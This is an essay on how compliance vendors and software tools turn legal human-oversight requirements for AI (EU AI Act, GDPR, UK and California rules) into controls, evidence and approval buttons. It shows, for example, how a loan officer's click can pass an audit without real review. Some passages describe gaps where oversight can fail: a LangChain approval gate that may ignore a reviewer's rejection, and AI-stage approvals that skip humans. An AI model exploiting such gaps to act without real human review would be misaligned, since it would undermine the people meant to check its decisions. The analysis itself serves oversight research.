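# How software and consulting vendors shape what counts as human oversight of AI

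## What the law asks for and who sells compliance

In AI regulation, human oversight means that people can monitor an AI system, understand what it produces, override it and stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires this for systems it classes as high-risk. Data-protection laws in the EU, the United Kingdom and California use a related idea, meaningful human involvement, to distinguish human decisions from automated ones. The statutes give little detail about what a reviewer must do. Software firms, auditors and consultants fill in that detail for many companies by selling them products that implement the legal requirement as an approval button, a form or a procedure. It is unclear whether those products help reviewers catch more mistakes or mainly produce records that a review took place.

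Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. An applicant enters her income and debts, the model returns a score below the bank's cut-off, and a loan officer glances at the score and clicks "decline". The record of that click does little to show whether a human oversaw the decision. To judge that, one would want to know whether the officer understood what the score measures, whether he looked at anything else in the file, how many applications he had to get through that day, and whether he could have approved the loan on his own authority.

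### The EU AI Act

The Act splits the duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the provider is the software company that supplies the scoring model, and the deployer is the bank. Annex III, the Act's main list of high-risk uses, includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, so the oversight rules cover the loan.

Article 14 begins with design. In the consolidated text of July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 4 then lists what the system must enable those people to do:

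- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to notice anomalies and malfunctions. A loan officer might need to know, for example, that the model has seen few self-employed applicants.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available.
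- (d) Decide in a particular case not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in its operation or halt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

All five are capacities, so the provider's product can meet the paragraph even if the officer never uses any of them. Items (d) and (e) are much easier to demonstrate than (a) to (c), since a screenshot can show that a button exists, while (a) to (c) concern the reviewer's understanding and awareness. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case, maximum caseload or required catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer detects and corrects). Its only countable requirement is for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive that requirement for police, migration,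 border and asylum work. A regulator who wanted to ask about results would still have some basis in the text, because paragraph 1 contains the word "effectively" and paragraph 2 gives the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Under paragraph 3, the provider chooses the oversight measures. It can build them into the system before sale, where that is technically feasible, identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

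The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties. A deployer must use the system as the instructions say and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or assists a decision about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources, but for the purpose of implementing "the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". If a bank complies with the internal-governance rules of financial-services law, the Act treats its monitoring duty as fulfilled.

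So the legislation makes suppliers partly responsible for defining oversight. This is reasonable because the supplier knows how its model fails, and a bank cannot add a stop button to software it does not control. But the supplier also wants to sell the system, and a scoring model appeals to buyers largely because it saves staff time. An oversight measure that took twenty minutes per application would eliminate most of that saving. Article 14 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which should limit how minimal a supplier can make them, though the supplier is the first to judge what is commensurate.

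Practitioners noticed the room for interpretation before any of the Act's duties applied. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews's article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), quotes the economist Johannes Walter, who complained that too many people treat oversight as a panacea. He added that there was little literature on what would improve, say, a judge's handling of AI advice. Cornelia Kutterer, whom Andrews also interviewed, suggested that companies follow the example of data-protection law, which already had a test for human involvement. Many have done so, but the test has a different legal function in data-protection law.

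### Data-protection law and the way out of it

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank may refuse loans this way only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. If the bank relies on contract or consent, it must also let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

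None of this applies if a person meaningfully took part in the decision. Europe's data-protection authorities wrote in 2017 that the involvement must be more than "a token review", and the EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that some credit scores themselves fall within the article. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, London's local-government technology office, and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two roles for human review in UK law. Review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and it is also a compliance task in its own right. A diligent loan officer can still take a credit decision outside data-protection law's special rules, which cover only "solely" automated decisions, but cannot change a credit-scoring system's high-risk status under the AI Act.

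Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person from their data. Significant automated decisions are generally lawful, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify types of case that do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

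The same section contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that wording, a working "approve" button would probably be enough to keep a decision out of that category. Article 22A requires involvement, and it is hard to describe an opportunity that nobody uses as involvement.

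The fullest official account of how much human involvement is needed is a draft. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published in March by the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out five criteria for the human reviewer of automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, have the training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. This applies to every decision about a person. Occasional spot-checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions. Having designed the system is not enough either. The draft also tells organisations to keep a record of how the human took part. A new body, the Information Commission,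 took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026 (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

The regulator had not issued a final version of the guidance by mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. *AI and recruitment*, a note from the law firm Edwin Coe, said the final text was expected later in the year, before a statutory code of practice. On 13 November the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. British companies therefore have to follow a statute that is already in force while the guidance explaining it is still a draft.

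California puts its test in the regulation itself. Its privacy rules cover "automated decisionmaking technology", defined as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and a business that brings in a qualifying human reviewer falls outside that definition. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes three conditions for the reviewer from the final text, which was narrowed from earlier drafts after broad criticism. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The loan officer who looked only at the score fails the second condition if the file contained any other relevant information.

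A business that meets the test avoids several duties. The National Law Review's *California Finalizes Groundbreaking Regulations on AI, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists them: giving notice before use, offering an opt-out in many situations, and explaining on request the logic involved and how the output figured in the decision. The article predicts that fairly senior staff will do the reviewing, because they have the authority to change decisions. Their time is expensive, which gives a company a reason to look for a cheaper way to meet the three conditions.

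The same incentive exists in Britain, and the regulator has described it openly. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on recruitment tools, says employers may either involve a human meaningfully, so that the decision "moves out of scope", or apply the safeguards. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed they had done the former, but the evidence it saw suggested otherwise. Hiring managers studied the high-scoring candidates and rejected the low-scoring ones with barely a look. According to Inside Privacy, the group consisted of more than thirty employers, all volunteers. That sample is too small and self-selected to give a rate for the whole economy, but it casts doubt on a figure in the ICO's own impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they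 used automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment infers that the practice is rare because many systems keep some human involvement, but it also notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support". If those labels are as unreliable as they were in recruitment, the 1% is too low.

Proof of human involvement is therefore valuable to a company, and the regulator looks partly to suppliers to help provide it. The recruitment chapter calls on developers to review how they design and market their tools in this respect, and suggests they may need to write new guidance for customers. The advertising report cautions that organisations need evidence about the systems they buy and should not rely on "labels or contract-based assurances alone".

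### When the duties apply

| Rule | Effect of real human involvement on a loan refusal | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system remains high-risk; oversight is one duty among several | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The article does not apply | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The special safeguards do not apply | 5 February 2026 |
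| California's automated-decision rules | The technology falls outside the rules | 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* shows the later dates for deployers. Vendors have therefore been selling products for Article 14 while no authority has had the power to enforce it, and their customers have no enforcement decision to compare those products against.

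### Controls, evidence, audits and certificates

Compliance vendors share a vocabulary that comes mostly from information security and financial auditing. A control is a specific measure that a company says it has, such as "a loan officer can override the score". Evidence is the file, log or screenshot that the company attaches to a control to show that the control exists. In an audit, someone compares the controls with a list of requirements, examines the evidence and reports the result. Auditors can check that a control exists on a given day, or sample records to see whether it operated over several months. A certificate is a certification body's statement that a company met a published standard.

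The question narrows at each step from law to company control to audit. Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. A company might write this up as the control "trained staff review all declined applications" and attach a training log, and an auditor might then confirm that the log covers everyone on the list. None of these steps requires anyone to check whether the reviewers overturn wrong refusals. Often the evidence is weaker than a training log. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight.

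Vendors also encourage customers to reuse existing compliance evidence for new laws. The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, has a page titled *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* that treats the whole British reform as a single control with its own code. The publisher maps this control to one in ISO 27701, an older privacy standard, and tells customers who already hold that standard that their existing evidence is "the starting point here rather than new work". The control's one-sentence description covers the safeguards for automated decisions but omits the test of whether a human was meaningfully involved.

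The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Vanta, which sells software for obtaining such certificates, warns in its *EU AI Act Checklist* that holding one does not automatically establish compliance with the Act. A European standard can carry more legal weight because following it can create a presumption of compliance. Modulos' *Best AI governance platforms* reports that the first such presumption took effect in October 2026 for quality management and part of the technical documentation, so it does not cover Article 14.

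### The sellers

The IAPP has tried to sort this market in its *AI Governance Vendor Report*, relying mainly on public information. According to a summary by the privacy vendor Captain Compliance, the report's four categories are policy and compliance, technical assessments, assurance and auditing, and consulting. For human oversight, it helps to group the sellers by what the customer receives instead.

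Governance platforms are software that lists a company's AI systems, maps them to legal requirements and tracks the controls and evidence for each. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), an interview with one of the research firm's analysts, advises buyers to look for a central inventory, support for the AI Act and ISO 42001, automatic enforcement of policies while a system runs, and tools that produce "audit-ready documentation". The buyers are mostly large organisations. Gartner's first comparison of these products, in June 2026, covered 13 vendors. IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* shows that they include general business-software companies (IBM, SAP and ServiceNow), specialists such as Credo AI and Holistic AI, and OneTrust, which built its business on privacy compliance. IBM also sells AI models,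 so it can sell a bank both an AI system and the software that documents oversight of it.

Vanta sells compliance automation, software that collects evidence and prepares a company for an audit or certificate. Its typical customer is a smaller firm whose clients want to see a certificate before they sign. Vanta's older product for reviewing who has access to which computer systems illustrates the method. A reviewer sees a list of accounts with buttons to accept or deny each one, the software stores the result, and an auditor can log in later and look through the history.

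Agent-building tools are kits for making AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as answering a customer and issuing a refund. Many include an approval feature that pauses the agent before an action until a person accepts or rejects it. Development teams buy these tools to build products, and the record of human approval is more or less a by-product. The UK regulator has started to ask how such systems fit the law. Its call for evidence opened on 8 October, and the six themes included accountability and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The answers will feed into the statutory code.

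Auditors and certifiers sell an outside opinion, and the company they examine normally pays for it. Captain Compliance's *AI governance vendors* lists O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, which audits individual algorithms, and PwC, which offers both governance advice and assurance. Consultancies, usually hired by legal, risk or privacy departments, write policies, decide with the client which systems count as high-risk, and design the review procedure that a platform then records. The money for all these services comes from companies that the law regulates or from their suppliers. Regulators buy very little, and the people affected by AI decisions, such as an applicant refused a bank loan, buy none.

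The software side of the market is small and growing fast. In August 2026, Gartner (2026) put spending on AI governance platforms at $275 million for the year, up 77%, and forecast $462 million for 2027. In February, it had forecast $492 million in AI governance spending for 2026. Gartner does not reconcile the two 2026 figures, and the February one may cover more than platforms, so together they support only a rough estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The August table covers software but has no line for auditors' or consultants' fees or for approval features in agent-building tools.

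Gartner, whose clients include technology vendors, also gives companies a reason to buy governance platforms. In its 2025 survey of 360 organisations, those with a platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve "high effectiveness in AI governance". The interview reporting this figure does not define effectiveness, and companies that pay for a platform probably also put more money and staff into other governance work.

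## What the products contain

Much of what compliance vendors sell is text, including lists of controls, questions for suppliers, examples of acceptable evidence, and rules for when a status turns green. Vendors publish a fair amount of it in help pages and white papers, so anyone can compare it with the statute. The power to override an output, item (d) of Article 14(4), is a useful clause to follow through these documents. It is among the easiest items to demonstrate, so a product that leaves out part of it will probably leave out more of the items about understanding and awareness.

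### From the power to override to the auditor's sample

The route from law to audit traced here is a composite, because no single vendor's public documents cover all of it. The texts are real, but they come from several organisations, some of which were not writing for the AI Act. The bank is an invented example. In one month its scoring model recommends 1,000 refusals, 50 of which are wrong, and the loan officers reverse two of those 50.

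The Act gives the officer this power "in any particular situation", so the text refers to a person deciding one application.

SureCloud, which sells governance software, turns this into a row called "Override and halt mechanism" in a table of oversight controls. SureCloud describes the mechanism as a technical capability to interrupt the system, with an audit trail, and assigns it to IT or the owner of the AI system. But interrupting the system is item (e) of the paragraph, and only the word "override" covers reversing one applicant's refusal. Another row calls for named individuals with authority to intervene, but an IT department could complete the override row without speaking to anyone in lending.

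The next step is a questionnaire, which large customers send to suppliers to find out what controls they have. These can be long. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, now offers 247 control objectives with 320 questions. Risk Ledger, whose software collects suppliers' answers, asks a yes/no question about human review. A supplier should answer yes if it has ensured, "as far as you are able", that its people reviewed and evaluated AI output before use. It must then describe how it ensures this in all circumstances, or upload a document.

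This item is stricter than SureCloud's control in one respect, because it concerns reviews that took place. However, a single yes has to cover all 1,000 refusals, and the words "as far as you are able" make it hard to answer no. A second Risk Ledger item, about automated decisions, is weaker because it covers only the capability to review output, test for expected results and keep enough records to spot odd ones.

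Drata sells compliance-automation software. Its *Example Evidence for Not Monitored Controls (ISO 42001)* lists evidence that customers can upload for controls the software does not monitor. One of these controls, DCF-810, is "Human Oversight over AI Systems". The examples for it are an oversight policy or procedure, proof of an approval workflow for a model or use case, and "oversight artifacts" such as review logs, tickets and monitoring dashboards. Drata adds that auditors may request more.

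Approving a use case does not include reviewing individual decisions. A committee that approved the scoring model in January has not looked at an application that arrives in June. The review log is better evidence because it concerns individual cases. At the illustrative bank, it would show two reversals in 1,000. That could mean that reviewers are missing errors or that the model is nearly perfect, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many of the refusals were wrong.

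Drata's library is more demanding on other subjects. For fairness, the example evidence includes bias-testing reports, evaluation metrics and remediation actions. An incident-response control, DCF-154, calls for the most recent test and its results. The format would allow a similar control for reviewers.

Sprinto, a competitor, comes closer to one. It tells customers to keep training records, a trail linking each AI recommendation to the final human decision and the reason for it, and records of drills in which staff practise overrides or emergency stops. A drill tests the reviewer to some extent, though practising an override is easier than noticing that one is needed. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is at the other extreme. Its text on myctrl.tools, a site that reproduces control libraries, lists a document defining which outputs count as high-risk as "core" evidence for the human review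 control, and the workflow for reviewing those outputs as "supplemental".

A commenter on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues that most current tools can show that someone recorded an override, but far fewer can show that the action was still reversible at that moment. At the bank, such a log could show that someone changed a refusal, but not whether they did so before the letter went out or after the applicant had lost the house she wanted to buy.

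C1Risk's *Control Library Compliance Status Documentation* lists separate criteria for a requirement to earn a green check on the dashboard: at least one linked internal control, at least one linked policy, and evidence linked to every one of those controls. These criteria depend on whether a file is attached, not on its contents, so a log with two reversals and a log with 45 would both earn the check. The evidence rule also has the odd side effect of requiring more from a company that links more controls, since one that links ten needs evidence for all ten.

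An auditor could recover some of what the earlier steps lost, because an auditor can look at the system itself. HITRUST, an American organisation that runs a security certification programme, requires AI applications to be designed so that operators can evaluate outputs before relying on them and intervene in actions the model initiates. Under its published assessment steps, assessors look for a policy, a procedure, implementation, measurement and a process for handling problems, using samples where possible. The example test for implementation is to review the application and confirm that operators can do both.

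At the bank, an assessor might open a few declined applications and confirm that the officer could have changed each result, which would be true of all 1,000. Even HITRUST's example for measurement concerns whether the application "allows" evaluation and intervention, although it also mentions reviews or tests of how effective the controls are. An assessor who took that part seriously might decide a sample of the files again from scratch and find some of the 48 mistakes that the officers missed. The example tests do not require this, and it would take far more work than confirming that officers can change a result.

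### A control library beside Article 14

Deeploy, a Dutch company that sells a governance platform, has published a full set of controls with partners including the testing and certification company Nemko. Stolk, Kleinloog and colleagues (2026) count 32 controls in *AI Governance & Control Framework*, though their chapter of controls seems to describe only 27. The four controls on human oversight cover monitoring, intervention, the competence of overseers, and redress for people affected by AI decisions. Controls on transparency and training partly overlap with Article 14(4), so a fair comparison has to include them.

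| Article 14(4) | Nearest control | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand capacities and limitations; monitor operation | People can effectively monitor the use case; documented information on capabilities and limitations | Monitoring survives. Understanding becomes a document for people to consult |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | No specific control; general AI literacy training | The item disappears by name |
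| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Outputs must be explainable and interpretable | A duty about the reviewer's reading becomes a property of the output |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Overseers can override outcomes | Override survives. Declining to use the system at all does not appear |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Overseers can intervene in operations | Intervention survives. The safe state does not appear |

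Automation bias is the clearest omission. The paper mentions "potential over-reliance on AI systems" in its background chapter, while explaining that nobody fully understands how generative models work, but the oversight controls don't mention it. The training control covers the dynamics, potential and risk of AI, so a good trainer could include over-reliance, but a company using the list would have no reason to notice if the trainer left it out.

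None of the controls sets a catch rate, a minimum review time or a caseload limit, and neither does Article 14. Deeploy's framework does require measurement of the model. Its accuracy control calls for metrics, continuous monitoring, alert thresholds and retraining when accuracy falls below acceptable levels. The competence control for human overseers requires only that they be equipped to perform their duties "effectively and reasonably" by giving feedback or overruling decisions. The framework would call for an alert if a model's accuracy fell by ten points, but nothing in it would reveal the same fall in the officers' catch rate.

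The paper includes a short list of signs that oversight is working. One sign, that humans catch AI problems before customers do, is the closest the paper comes to an outcome measure. It is a good test, and a company could apply it by counting the problems found by reviewers and those reported in complaints, but the paper gives no method or threshold.

The ICO's *Human review*, a page for technical and compliance staff, covers more than this. It names automation bias as a cause of reviews that are not meaningful. It expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough resources to spend appropriate time on each task, to log every override with the reason for it, and to make sure reviewers are independent. It also suggests, as an option, "mystery shopping", in which the organisation uses deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewers' input is meaningful.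 The regulator does not specify how many cases are manageable, so a bank could still choose a number that suits its budget, but it would at least have to record that number and defend it.

Stolk and colleagues recognize that documents can replace oversight. In a box headed "Beyond Compliance Theater", they discuss Robodebt, the Australian government's automated system for reclaiming welfare payments. In their account, the scheme had extensive formal controls, but critical warnings never reached anyone with the power to act on them. They write that the paperwork "masked the absence of genuine oversight". They conclude that more assessments would not have helped, and that the right controls have to operate at the right moments in a system's life.

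The paper also warns that documenting AI systems in ServiceNow or OneTrust, without dedicated processes and oversight, creates false confidence. The warning seems right, but ServiceNow and OneTrust compete with Deeploy, and the paper offers Deeploy's platform as the remedy. The paper's own oversight controls would also do little to help an auditor distinguish real oversight from a show of it. A company could claim all four controls by having a monitoring procedure, an override function, a training log and a complaints form, even if nobody with power listened to the reviewers.

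### Microsoft's templates and score

Microsoft sells the same kind of product on a much larger scale. Its *Build and manage assessments in Compliance Manager* advertises templates for over 360 regulations. Four paid templates concern AI: they cover the EU AI Act, two ISO standards including ISO 42001, and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. A customer picks a regulation and the services it applies to, then gets a list of controls, each with "improvement actions" to complete. Some actions are technical, such as changing a setting, and others are organisational, such as adopting a policy.

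According to the documentation, the AI templates help with requirements "such as monitoring AI interactions and preventing data loss in AI applications". Microsoft has other products that do both. A longer Microsoft guide to governing AI for compliance has nine steps, including message retention, legal searches and content filters. Every step uses a Microsoft product, and none covers how a person should review an AI system's decision. Suppliers naturally describe the parts of a law that their software can handle, and a customer who starts from a supplier's list may come to see those parts as most of the law.

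Completed actions earn points towards a compliance score. Microsoft awards 27 points for a preventative action that users cannot bypass and 9 for one that relies on users to follow a policy. Actions that detect or correct problems earn 3 points if they are mandatory and 1 if they depend on the user. This weighting makes sense for computer security, where encryption that nobody can switch off protects data better than a memo asking staff to encrypt their files.

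Microsoft's scoring scheme would work badly for human oversight. Suppose a bank blocks every refusal until an officer clicks "confirm". That looks like a preventative action that users cannot bypass, which is worth 27 points. An officer who reads the file to check whether the score is wrong would earn only 1 point, because this work detects a problem and depends on the officer's diligence. These classifications are illustrative, since Microsoft's scoring page gives no values for oversight actions. But the difficulty comes from the scheme itself, which gives the least credit to whatever depends on a person's judgement.

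The status of an action can also depend on what the customer reports. According to Microsoft's *Working with improvement actions in Compliance Manager*, the software can test some technical settings automatically. For other actions, the customer's staff select a status from a menu and upload documents, images or videos. "Passed" is supposed to mean that an assessor has verified the work, but the assessor may be a colleague. The consultancy eGroup's *Improve Your Tenant's Compliance with Purview Compliance Manager* shows a data-labelling action being marked as "Implemented" and the score going up by 27 points. Microsoft also lets customers update many actions at once from a spreadsheet, so that newcomers can "quickly start increasing their overall compliance score".

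A control passes if at least one of its actions has passed and the rest have either passed or been declared "out of scope". For example, a hypothetical bank that passed "adopt an oversight policy" and declared "train reviewers" out of scope would pass the control. To guard against tampering, the software prevents anyone from deleting evidence once an action has passed or failed, and it lets customers export the history of test results.

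Microsoft warns that its recommendations do not guarantee compliance and that customers must evaluate for themselves how effective their controls are. The warning is fair and probably good legal advice, but it leaves the bank to do an evaluation it may have hoped the product would provide.

### What an approval button can carry

The products described so far keep records about oversight, but the approval features in agent-building tools can stop an agent from acting.

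LangChain makes software for building AI agents, including a component that pauses an agent before selected actions. The developer lists the actions that need a person's decision, such as writing to a file or running a database command. When the agent proposes one, the software saves the agent's state and waits. The person can approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer if the agent has asked a question. The action does not run before the person decides, so this gives stronger control than a log that someone reads afterward.

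The developer makes most of the choices that determine whether the pause is useful, including which actions trigger it, which of the four answers the reviewer may give, and what description the reviewer sees. The standard text at the top of a request is "Tool execution requires approval", which would not help a loan officer much. The developer can also add a rule that automatically approves some actions based on their details. Several proposed actions currently arrive in one batch by default, but LangChain recommends separate requests for new agents and plans to make them the default.

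LangChain warns in its documentation that the software applies the automatic rule a second time when the agent resumes. If the rule then gives a different result, the action may run and the software ignores the reviewer's answer, "even a reject". Suppose a rule pauses only applications marked "new", and a colleague changes the mark while the officer is reading. The action may then run even if the officer rejects it. LangChain tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same action, but an auditor could not tell from a screenshot of the reject button whether a developer had done so.

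Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents and automated workflows, lets an AI model approve or reject requests. Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* describes a process with manual and AI stages, which developers find under a connector named "Human in the loop". In a manual stage, a named person approves or rejects the request. In an AI stage, a model processes the request and the company's written instructions, then returns a decision with a rationale.

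In Microsoft's example, a model first screens each expense claim. If it approves a claim of $5,000 or less, the process ends without a human decision. A larger claim goes to a manager, then to a second model that checks the budget, and then to the finance department. By default, the process also ends if the first model rejects a claim of any size.

This design may be sensible for taxi receipts, where an employee can complain to the finance department about a wrongly rejected claim. In lending, the same design would have people review the large loans that the model recommended approving, while refusals, for which applicants most need a reviewer, would go out unseen. Microsoft advises care with financial transactions, legal decisions and personnel matters, and recommends ensuring that such processes reach a human stage. A developer can change the default. The documentation also describes humans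 as always in control because they can configure what follows an AI decision. That control belongs to the person who designed the process, and the UK regulator's draft guidance explicitly states that designing a system does not count as involvement in its decisions.

In its launch announcement, Microsoft argues that AI approvals turn days of waiting into seconds, cut costs and reduce errors, because the AI follows the company's rules exactly. The claim about speed is plausible, but Microsoft supports the claim about errors only with an enthusiastic comment from a "digital transformation specialist" and gives no measurements.

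An approval feature does well on the timing and influence parts of the legal test. Pausing before the action lets a person decide while the outcome can still change, and a working reject option gives that person real influence over it. Software can also tie an approval to one exact action, which people handling documents often fail to do. GovInsider's opinion piece *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who said he had found the invented cases in an AI-written draft and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft was filed anyway. A system that released only the approved version would have prevented this.

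The products give reviewers only some of the information they need. The screen can show the applicant's income, debts and the reasons for the score, but only if somebody decided to put them there, and the reviewer may not know what is missing. The products also give reviewers only some of the authority they need. The software can let a reviewer reject the model's recommendation, but it cannot protect him from a manager who asks why he rejects more recommendations than his colleagues do.

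An approval button does almost nothing to ensure that reviewers have enough time or competence. LangChain's pause can last as long as the reviewer needs, but a reviewer with 200 more requests waiting does not really have that long. The record of a click also doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the scoring model. A company could let only trained staff approve requests, or limit how many each person receives in a day. These features would be useful, but they would still depend on good training and a sensible limit.

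Some vendors now measure whether approval steps exist. LatticeFlow AI's *Human Approval for High-Risk Actions* describes an evaluation that checks whether an application's design includes an approval gate for every action its operator has designated as high-risk. The evaluation may flag other risky actions, but only as remarks that do not affect the score. An operator who designates few actions as high-risk can therefore score well more easily.

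### The case for templates

Testing oversight properly is hard, so it would be unfair to judge these products against a perfect alternative. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to experiments. A checklist would turn Article 14 into items such as "There is a stop button" or "The human oversight person has been made aware" of the tendency to overtrust AI. An experiment would measure whether overseers monitoring a system for a set period notice the bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

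The experiment tests what matters, but it needs specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and its results may not carry over to another workplace. The company might also have to repeat it whenever the software or the staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with the experiment, for example by adding a test where the checklist gives no clear result. Their position paper has no new data, but one of them works at Germany's federal information-security office, so at least one public authority employs someone who has studied the problem. Nearly all the products above are at the checklist end of the range, though Sprinto's drills are a step closer to an experiment.

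Vendors can reasonably argue that a checklist is much better than nothing. A small lender without a compliance department gets little guidance from the word "effectively", and Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about the rules may keep such firms from using AI at all. A template gives the lender a first list of tasks and people to assign them to. Vanta's *How ISO 42001 helps with EU AI Act compliance* estimates that the standard and the Act overlap by 40 to 50% in their high-level requirements, so a customer can reuse policies and evidence. Stolk and colleagues estimate that governance costs a company with fewer than 50 staff €30,000 to €50,000 in the first year. Both figures come from sellers, but sharing the drafting work among hundreds of customers plausibly makes it cheaper.

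Traceability is the stronger part of the argument. In *AI governance that runs on a schedule*, Modulos promises that each piece of evidence stays attached to the claim it supports, so that when a regulator or customer has a question, "you export the answer instead of assembling it". Such records are useful to people outside the company. If the refused applicant complains, somebody can find out who confirmed the refusal and when. Anyone who later wants to measure a catch rate will need a log of what the model recommended and what the reviewer did, and the company itself needs records to show that its oversight works.

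Shared text is also easier to keep up to date. Microsoft notifies customers when a template changes, and OneTrust already shows the postponed dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties. Stolk and colleagues' February 2026 paper still bases its sales pitch on the August 2026 deadline, with a note that the timetable might change.

But customers also share the mistakes. The same paper says that fully automated decisions with significant effects require "explicit consent or legitimate interest". Legitimate interest is a general ground for processing personal data, but it is not among the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank that followed this advice could automatically refuse loans on a basis the law does not allow. Vendors also contradict each other. Vanta writes that high-risk systems require evaluation by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority, while Stolk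 and colleagues say that most systems go through internal assessment. Stolk and colleagues are correct about credit scoring. Under Article 43 of the Act, the supplier of the scoring model assesses its own oversight measures.

Some of the commercial claims are poorly sourced. Stolk and colleagues say several times that organisations with good AI governance grow two to three times faster, and attribute this to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard. Their footnote links to the centre's topic page on AI ethics and governance and does not identify a study.

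All of this evidence consists of documents, which show only what a product accepts or allows. One bank could satisfy Drata's oversight control, DCF-810, with a two-page policy, while another could satisfy it with the results of a monthly exercise in which it hides known errors among real applications and counts how many its officers find. Drata's public pages don't show which kind of customer is more common.

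## Theories of how compliance practice shapes the law

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity holds that the organisations a law regulates gradually shape what it means, and that courts end up adopting their version. Suppose a bank can satisfy an oversight control with either a two-page policy or a monthly test of its loan officers. If courts and regulators accept the policy, the bank gains little by paying for the test. Edelman's theory describes how they come to accept it. Waldman (2020), a law professor, sets out the theory in *Privacy Law's False Promise* and applies it to privacy compliance, where he interviewed engineers, privacy staff and vendors.

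### From a vague law to a court that defers

Edelman worked mainly on Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. The process she describes begins with an ambiguous law. Title VII does not define discrimination or explain how a court should recognise it, much as the AI Act does not define "effectively" and British law leaves the definition of "meaningful" to guidance.

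In American workplaces, personnel managers, in-house lawyers and consultants told companies how to comply with the duty not to discriminate. Their job was to protect the employer, and they framed the duty as a litigation risk to minimise. An employer can lower that risk by making fairer decisions or by documenting its decisions better, and documentation is often cheaper.

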